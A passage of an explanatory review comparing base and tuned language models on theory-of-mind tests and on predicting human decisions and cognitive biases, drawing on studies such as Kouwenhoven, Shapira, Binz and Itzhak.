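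People show the same bias. Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" made people more likely to name the old place, and the size of this effect was near the middle of the range for their 41 models. The statistics of language could explain this bias in people, but not how well people use what the character saw.

To test whether "thinks" causes the bias, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the activations of the tuned OLMo 2 7B model. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the ending and subtracted the activations for "goes to" from those for "thinks". They then added the difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model read a story they hadn't used to compute it.

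In passages with "goes to", adding the pattern raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs. Subtracting it did the opposite, both in those passages and in passages with "thinks". This is good evidence that the ending pushes the model toward one place or the other, but weaker evidence about the word "thinks" itself, because the endings also differ in other words, such as "in" and "from".

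### What tuning changed

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the base models with versions tuned to follow instructions and versions tuned further for reasoning. Instruction tuning raised the log odds of a right answer by 0.33, with a 95% credible interval of 0.07 to 0.57. The log odds for the reasoning versions were 0.74 higher than for the base models, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.39. If a base model got 60% of answers right, its instruction-tuned version would get about 68% and its reasoning version about 76%.

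The study presents these as overall gains, but they may apply to only one kind of passage. In a regression with interaction terms, coefficients like these normally describe a reference condition, as b₁ does in the design for a false belief test. The researchers used R, and with its default settings the reference would be false belief passages with "thinks". The models' bias already favors the right answer in those passages. The study's other coefficients fit this reading.

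If that is right, instruction tuning had a larger effect on false belief passages with "goes to". An interaction of 0.37 brings the gain there to 0.70, which doubles the odds of a right answer. For the reasoning versions, the interactions more than cancel the gain, so these models do slightly worse than the base models on false beliefs with "goes to" and on true beliefs with "thinks". But the researchers scored the probability of the next word, so the reasoning versions could not write out their reasoning before answering.

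In the OLMo 2 family, the effect of tuning differed by model size. SFT and DPO improved the smaller models' accuracy on false beliefs and mostly left their accuracy on true beliefs unchanged, so these models probably got better at using what the character saw. The 32-billion-parameter model gained little on false beliefs, where it had little room to improve, and lost a lot of accuracy on true beliefs. Its tuned versions were more likely to choose the old place even when the character had watched the move. A test with only false belief stories would not have shown this loss.

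Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the largest model had learned the usual structure of false belief tests and was matching new stories to it. That would explain its bias toward the object's original location, but not why tuning made the bias worse.

They also used the comparison to test the idea that tuning rewards cooperation, but the results give it only limited support. A model that had become better at taking other people's perspectives should do better on both true and false beliefs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, because the "instruct" group mixes different kinds of training. K2-V2's developer used only SFT, Llama 3's used SFT and DPO, and OLMo's added RLVR.

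### Why the two studies can disagree

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a gain from tuning, while Trott and colleagues found no significant effect on the same passages. One reason may be that Trott and colleagues averaged each model's results across true and false beliefs. If tuning makes a model more likely to choose the object's original location, the model does better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, so the average may barely change. The regression by Kouwenhoven and colleagues keeps the two conditions separate.

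The studies also treat uncertainty differently. Trott and colleagues had 41 data points, one for each model, and compared tuned models with base models of different families and sizes. That makes a change of a few points hard to detect, so their finding is compatible with a modest benefit from tuning. Comparing each tuned model with its own base version would be more sensitive. Kouwenhoven and colleagues analyzed every answer separately, which gives far more data. However, their regression allowed for differences between model families but not between stories. The 192 passages come from only 12 stories, so the regression's intervals are probably too narrow.

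The models differ as well. Only Kouwenhoven and colleagues included reasoning versions, and only Trott and colleagues included Pythia.

Choices unrelated to tuning can affect scores as much as tuning does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B averaged 64% at the end of pretraining. In Trott and colleagues' study, its released base version was among the best performers, and the top score in the sample was 74.5%. The released version had also been through mid-training, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change during that phase. The studies also treated places whose names span several tokens differently. Trott and colleagues added the tokens' log probabilities, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied a correction. It isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

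### Rewarding right answers about beliefs

In the comparisons so far, developers had tuned the models for general use. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a model directly on theory-of-mind questions. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already tuned, and used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), giving a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0.1 for the right format. They trained seven versions on different combinations of three datasets, with 900 examples from each.

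| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, false beliefs in conversations | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| HiToM, nested beliefs | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| ExploreToM, stories designed to be difficult | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM, not used in training | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |

The first three rows show a model trained only on that dataset, and the last row gives the range for all seven versions. The scores before training are for step-by-step answers.

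The gains did not carry over to OpenToM, even when the model had trained on all three datasets. They also did not carry over to a new kind of question about the same conversations. A model that got 91.5% of FANToM's two-choice questions right scored 40.9% when it had to list which characters knew something, slightly below its 43.0% before training.

The results on HiToM are the clearest sign that the model had learned a shortcut. Before training, accuracy fell from 66% on questions about one person's belief to 34% on beliefs nested four deep (what Anne thinks Bill thinks Carol thinks Dave thinks). After training on one to three levels, accuracy rose as the questions got harder, from 73% on one level to 94% on four, which the model had never practiced. Another version, trained only on the four-level questions, got 86% of those right but only 35% of the simplest ones, which someone who can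 work out four levels should also be able to answer. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model was exploiting patterns in HiToM's stories, which a program had generated from templates.

One possible exception is the model trained on FANToM, which got 90% of OpenToM's simplest questions about location right, up from 79%. But there were only 100 such questions, so the gain is about two standard errors, and it is the best result from seven models.

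Very little feedback was enough to produce these gains. With 900 examples, eight answers to each and ten passes through the data, one training run gives 72,000 rewards. Each reward has three possible values, so the total is at most

72,000 × log₂(3) ≈ 114,000 bits ≈ 14 kilobytes

All the rankings used to train InstructGPT held at most 77 kilobytes of information. A small amount of feedback can therefore greatly change a model's score on one theory-of-mind test, but Sarangi and Salam's experiment doesn't show that human feedback does so. Labelers rank answers to a wide range of prompts, which gives a model less opportunity to learn one dataset's quirks. Sarangi and Salam also tested only one small model, and they cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that reported more positive results.

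### Altered stories

If tuning improves a model's score, the model may have become better at tracking beliefs or at recognizing the test. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends testing simpler explanations such as associative learning, as researchers do with animals.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) had already tried this with two of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5, a tuned model, did well on both. Ullman then made small changes that should have reversed the answer, and measured the probability the model gave to the answer that was now wrong. Each story had one ending that used "believes" or "thinks" and another that described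 what Sam loves eating or where a character will look.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer after "believes" or "thinks" | Wrong answer after the other ending |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled and labeled the bag herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
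| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The wrong answer was less probable with the second ending in all eight cases. This looks a lot like the effect of "thinks" that Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured three years later, although the endings about Sam also differ in other ways. The model may have been responding partly to the verb and partly to the story's familiar structure.

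Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but can't work out 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. This argument is persuasive when the failures follow a pattern, as they do here. But Jones and colleagues point out that Ullman didn't test the altered stories on people or use a larger set of stories. Some of the stories are also confusing. In the last one, Mark moves the cat and then "doesn't know" what happened while he was away.

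The results can also depend on irrelevant details. Ullman's first draft reported that the model gave the wrong answer about the transparent bag with both endings. He later traced one of these errors to an extra space in the prompt.

To interpret any gain from tuning, researchers therefore need stories in which the usual answer is wrong. Strachan and colleagues also used such stories for the faux pas test.

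### Consistency between situations

A language model could also handle altered stories well by learning a separate rule for each kind. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests for something more general. It defines a theory of mind as a single model of how beliefs and desires cause actions. This model needn't resemble the human one, but it should give consistent answers across situations with the same structure.

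The researchers tested GPT-4o in two such situations. In the first, a man chooses between a box of fruit beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. In the second, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. They varied what the man likes, what he believes about each option and what is really there, which gave 243 versions of each situation. Each version of the first has an exact counterpart in the second.

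GPT-4o's predictions fitted a humanlike model better than any simpler one in both situations, though less closely for the films. But its predictions about the fruit correlated only moderately with its predictions about the films (r = 0.48). When it had to work backward from an action, its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well between the situations (r = 0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly matched at all (r = 0.18). Its inferences also often conflicted with its own predictions. For example, it might infer a desire from an action and then fail to predict that action from the desire.

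The two situations may be less equivalent than the design assumes. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a consistent reasoner might make different choices. That objection doesn't apply to the conflicts within a single situation. Tuning may also have lowered some of the correlations, which compare probabilities. If tuning pushed those probabilities toward 0% or 100%, a small change in the model's preference could look like a complete reversal.

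Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and Ullman tested only GPT-3.5. Neither study included a base model, so their results can't show whether tuning made the models' answers more or less consistent. Giving both situations to an open base model and its tuned version would test this. If tuning improved the model's general understanding of other minds, the tuned version's answers about the fruit and the films should agree more closely than the base model's, and its predictions should fit better with its own inferences.

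## Base and tuned models as predictors of human decisions and biases

Most adults answer false belief tests correctly, but on many other psychological tests, most people give an answer that is wrong by some standard. Researchers who use a language model as a stand-in for human participants need it to make the same kinds of errors as people, equally often. Tuning can make a model more accurate but less likely to answer as people do.

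Consider a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble is worth $3,200 on average, so it is the right choice for someone who cares only about the average payout. Suppose that 80% of people take the sure $3,000 anyway. If a model gives the sure option a probability of p, its average penalty for predicting these people is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

This is the penalty from pretraining, applied to people's choices instead of the next word. The table compares three invented models.

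| Model | Probability of taking the sure $3,000 | Probability of taking the better gamble | Penalty for predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 30% | 0.53 |
| Tuned to maximize the average payout | 5% | 95% | 2.41 |
| Tuned to give the popular answer | 99% | 1% | 0.93 |

The model tuned to maximize the payout makes the best decisions but is the least accurate at predicting what people choose. The model tuned to give the popular answer also predicts people's choices less accurately than the base model does, because it assigns almost no probability to gambling, which 20% of people choose.

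### Predicting moves in repeated games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions to test which better predicted 10,050 human decisions in games.

The decisions came from four families of games with several rounds. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value the longer they take. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes products to a buyer, who must decide whether to believe the descriptions. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The fourth family consists of two simple games, each played ten times in a row: the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect, and the battle of the sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The human players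 were not told beforehand that their opponents were all language models or strategies taken from one.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the game so far, then looked up the probability it assigned to each possible choice. If a model gave "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, they ignored all other words and recorded the probability of acceptance as 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. They then correlated these probabilities with what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The version with the higher correlation won the comparison, however small the difference.

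| Setting | Wins for base models | Wins for tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models beat tuned models at predicting human choices in repeated games by nearly 10 to 1, but that ratio depends on which comparisons are counted. Testing 120 pairs of base and tuned models on four families of games gave 480 comparisons. The researchers dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, or if both models' correlations with people were below 0.3. That left 235. With all 480 included, base models won 380 to 100, or just under 4 to 1.

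The better model in each comparison was still only a modest predictor of people's decisions. In bargaining, for example, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, which accounts for about 20% of the variation. The tuned version's correlation was −0.03. Only four of the 480 comparisons included a model that reached 0.5. Single yes-or-no decisions are hard to predict, so even a perfect model of people would have a correlation well below 1.

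Shapira and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the result is due to chance, but they calculated it as if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models and some base models appear in more than one pair. The more convincing evidence is that base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

### Why tuned models win when there is no history

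Tuned models were better than base models at predicting how people play a game once. Across 2,416 games and about 93,000 decisions, the tuned model predicted better in 57 of 71 base-tuned pairs. It also predicted better in 62 of 90 pairs on lotteries, where people choose between two gambles without an opponent.

In the first round of the repeated games, tuned models also predicted human decisions better than base models, by 61 wins to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. The last two margins could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, base models predicted better, by 82 wins to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

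Shapira and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to a "normative bias". They argue that raters reward answers that describe how people should behave, so a tuned model predicts people well when they behave that way and badly when they bluff or retaliate. People have more reason to retaliate in later rounds of a game.

The experiments exclude several other explanations for the base models' advantage. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both versions got plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat format, so the advantage did not depend on the researchers' original choice to give only the tuned models a chat format, which might have favored the base models. Base models also won by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided, which rules out that tuned models lost only because they answered as if asked for advice. General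 damage from tuning should have made the tuned models worse on the lotteries too, and they were not.

The direct evidence for a normative bias is weaker. For the games played once, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Tuned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, against 0.28 for base models. But people's choices also correlated with the equilibrium, at 0.62, so any model that gets better at predicting people in these games will probably move closer to the equilibrium, whether or not it is biased toward it.

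The account also combines two meanings of "normative" that can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the equilibrium is for both to defect. A rater who likes fair and cooperative answers would favor cooperating, so raters' approval should push a model away from the equilibrium. Yet tuned models won in this game by 57 to 14. Perhaps tuning taught them more textbook game theory, which has little to do with raters' approval.

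Another possibility is that base models make better use of a person's earlier choices. After the first round, the prompt includes a record of those choices. Someone who has rejected three low offers will probably reject a fourth, and pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns in text. A tuned model may treat each round as a new problem. This would explain why base models take the lead in the second round, and the explanation doesn't depend on what raters approve of. One of the researchers' prompts left out the dialogue history. That prompt might have helped test this idea, but too few pairs gave usable answers.

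### Predicting people in hundreds of experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison. They compiled Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They gave these transcripts to base and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and calculated the penalty for each human response, as in the $3,000 example.

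Base models predicted people better than tuned models in almost every comparison, but usually not by much. The difference in Cohen's d, a standardized effect size, was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models tuned to reason. If the penalties were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random penalty from the tuned model's results was worse than a random one from the base model's about 53% of the time. A small difference can produce a lopsided count of wins if it is nearly always in the same direction.

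Overconfidence alone would raise the tuned models' penalties, as it did for the invented model that gave the popular answer. Binz and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each model's most probable answer matched the person's. Overconfidence doesn't change which answer is most probable, so it wouldn't affect this count. The tuned models matched people less often than the base models did, so tuning had also changed which answers they favored.

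The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to d = 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people over the Qwen generations. A researcher who found no harm from tuning in an older model therefore can't assume the same of its successor. Telling a model the participant's age, gender, nationality and similar details made almost no difference to its predictions of that person.

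Binz and colleagues found that tuning made predictions worse in every area of psychology they examined, including risky choice. This seems to contradict the lottery result of Shapira and colleagues. But Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 transcripts, which include all of a person's earlier choices in the session, while Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery by itself. Both results would make sense if base models are better at using those earlier choices. The scoring could also explain the difference, since overconfidence usually affects a penalty more than a correlation. Researchers could test both explanations by giving the base and tuned versions of a model the same lotteries, with and without the person's earlier choices, and scoring the predictions with both a penalty and a correlation.

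### Biases that disappear and biases that appear

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

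Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) reported in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* that GPT-3 made the same kind of intuitive error as people, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided it. ChatGPT therefore reasoned better than GPT-3 but imitated people less closely.

Tuning may be the cause, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT also differ in other ways. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) discusses several explanations. ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, but it still solved most of the problems when the researchers prevented this. OpenAI's trainers had written both sides of sample conversations, and ChatGPT's training data probably included similar puzzles, which may explain why the errors disappeared.

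Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found changes in the other direction in *Instructed to Bias*. One of their tests includes a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and a second choice with both probabilities divided by four. In the second, people tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

Either choice can be reasonable by itself, but the combination is hard to defend. Let u(x) be how much a person values x dollars, with u(0) = 0. Someone who takes the sure money has

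u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000)

So a person who maximizes expected value in this sense should choose the $3,000 both times, however much they dislike risk. People's tendency to switch is called the certainty effect.

The researchers measured this effect by how much more often a model chose the $3,000 when that amount was certain. They also measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The belief scores in the table show how much more often a model recognized that an argument was invalid when its conclusion was unbelievable than when the argument was about made-up things.

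| Models | Certainty effect, base | Certainty effect, tuned | Belief bias, base | Belief bias, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci and text-davinci-003 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned models behaved more like people on both tests. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which adding an inferior option changes the choice between two others.

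The base models could have scored near zero without being rational. A model that picks at random, or always picks the first option, also scores zero, because its choices don't depend on which version of the question it gets. To show a bias, a model has to be able to respond to the details of the question, and tuning may have supplied that ability or made it easier to elicit. The scoring could also have contributed to the difference between base and tuned models, because the researchers read the tuned models' written answers but compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers for the base models.

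### Swapping the tuning data

A bias that appears after tuning could come from the tuning data, or it could come from pretraining and become visible only when the model starts answering questions properly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate these two sources.

The study began with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose existing tuned versions had opposite biases. Tuned OLMo had a certainty score of −0.13, meaning that it chose the $3,000 less often when the payout was certain, and tuned T5 scored 0.17. OLMo had been tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

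The researchers first measured how much of a bias score is due to chance. They tuned each model on its own data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Some biases changed considerably between runs. Across the biases, the average of the three runs correlated moderately with the original tuned model, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

They then swapped the data, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again three times each, which gave 12 newly tuned models in all. A bias that comes from pretraining should appear in a model whichever dataset it is tuned on, while a bias that comes from the tuning data should appear in both models when they are tuned on that data.

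| Combination | Expected bias if it comes from pretraining | Expected bias if it comes from the tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 | Negative | Negative |
| OLMo tuned on Flan | Negative | Positive |
| T5 tuned on Tulu-2 | Positive | Negative |
| T5 tuned on Flan | Positive | Positive |

The swapped models in the middle two rows distinguish between the explanations. On the certainty effect and one measure of belief bias, scores stayed negative for most OLMo-based models and positive for most T5-based models, as expected if the biases come from pretraining.

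To look beyond these cases, the researchers described each model by a list of 32 bias scores and measured the distance between every two lists. They grouped the models once by pretraining and once by tuning data, and checked which grouping put models with similar scores together.

| Grouping | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
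| By tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |

Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two different datasets. But the paper's conclusion that pretraining is the main source of bias is stronger than these results justify. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, so much of the variation came from other sources, including chance.

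The experiment may also understate what tuning can do. To save computing power, the researchers used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the two models before tuning. The Llama 2 and Mistral results partly address these objections, because the developers of those models had tuned all the parameters and the two models are about the same size.

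The swapped datasets contained example answers, so the experiment doesn't test preference training. A researcher could apply the same design to preferences by taking two SFT models with opposite biases and training each separately on both sets of preference pairs. If the biases moved with the pairs, they would have come from the preference data.

### The same effect with different errors

A bias score is the difference between two averages, so a model can match the human score while making quite different mistakes from people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks.

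In one task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Both people and the models were more likely to give a false "match" for a lure, such as a letter that appeared three places back. But the models also gave a false "match" for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. Looking only at the effect of lures would have missed this difference.

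The models' stated confidence was also less informative than people's. Hou and colleagues measured how often a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 71% for people and 57% for models. For the 41 models with usable token probabilities, those probabilities did much better than stated confidence, at 76%, so they contained information about which answers were right that the confidence ratings left out.

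In another task, a participant can bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, got 87% of its answers right but always bet one sweet. When the researchers labeled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. These models' bets reflect their preference for a letter more than their confidence.

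The main results of *CogBattery* don't separate base from tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning caused any of these differences. Running the same tasks on matched pairs of base and tuned models would help explain the biases that appear with tuning. If a tuned model shows a human bias but its other errors are unlike people's, it has probably not become more humanlike overall.

### Tuning on people's choices

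Tuning can also make a model better at predicting people. RLHF trains a model on the answers people prefer to receive, but a developer can instead train it on the answers people gave in experiments. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B tuned this way on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than its base model did, by an average d of 0.28, which is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning.

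In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) did the same with 14 base models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, tuning reduced the average penalty of the smallest Qwen3 model from 0.731 to 0.528, so the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice, e^(−penalty), rose from 48% to 59%. Under some settings, a model of this size matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

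These gains could come from a shortcut, such as assuming that people will repeat their last choice. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the task details and outcomes with generic placeholders while keeping the person's earlier choices. The models lost about 76% of their gains, so most of the improvement depended on the task details and outcomes.

After tuning, all 14 small models beat the best untuned model, Qwen3-14B, on experiments like those in their training, but only three beat it on 18 new kinds of experiment. Qwen3-14B is a demanding comparison for the smallest models, which may still have improved on their own base versions. Larger models kept a clear advantage on the new experiments, but size made little difference on familiar ones after tuning. Adding more participants from the same experiments brought diminishing gains, so a more varied set of experiments would probably help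 more.
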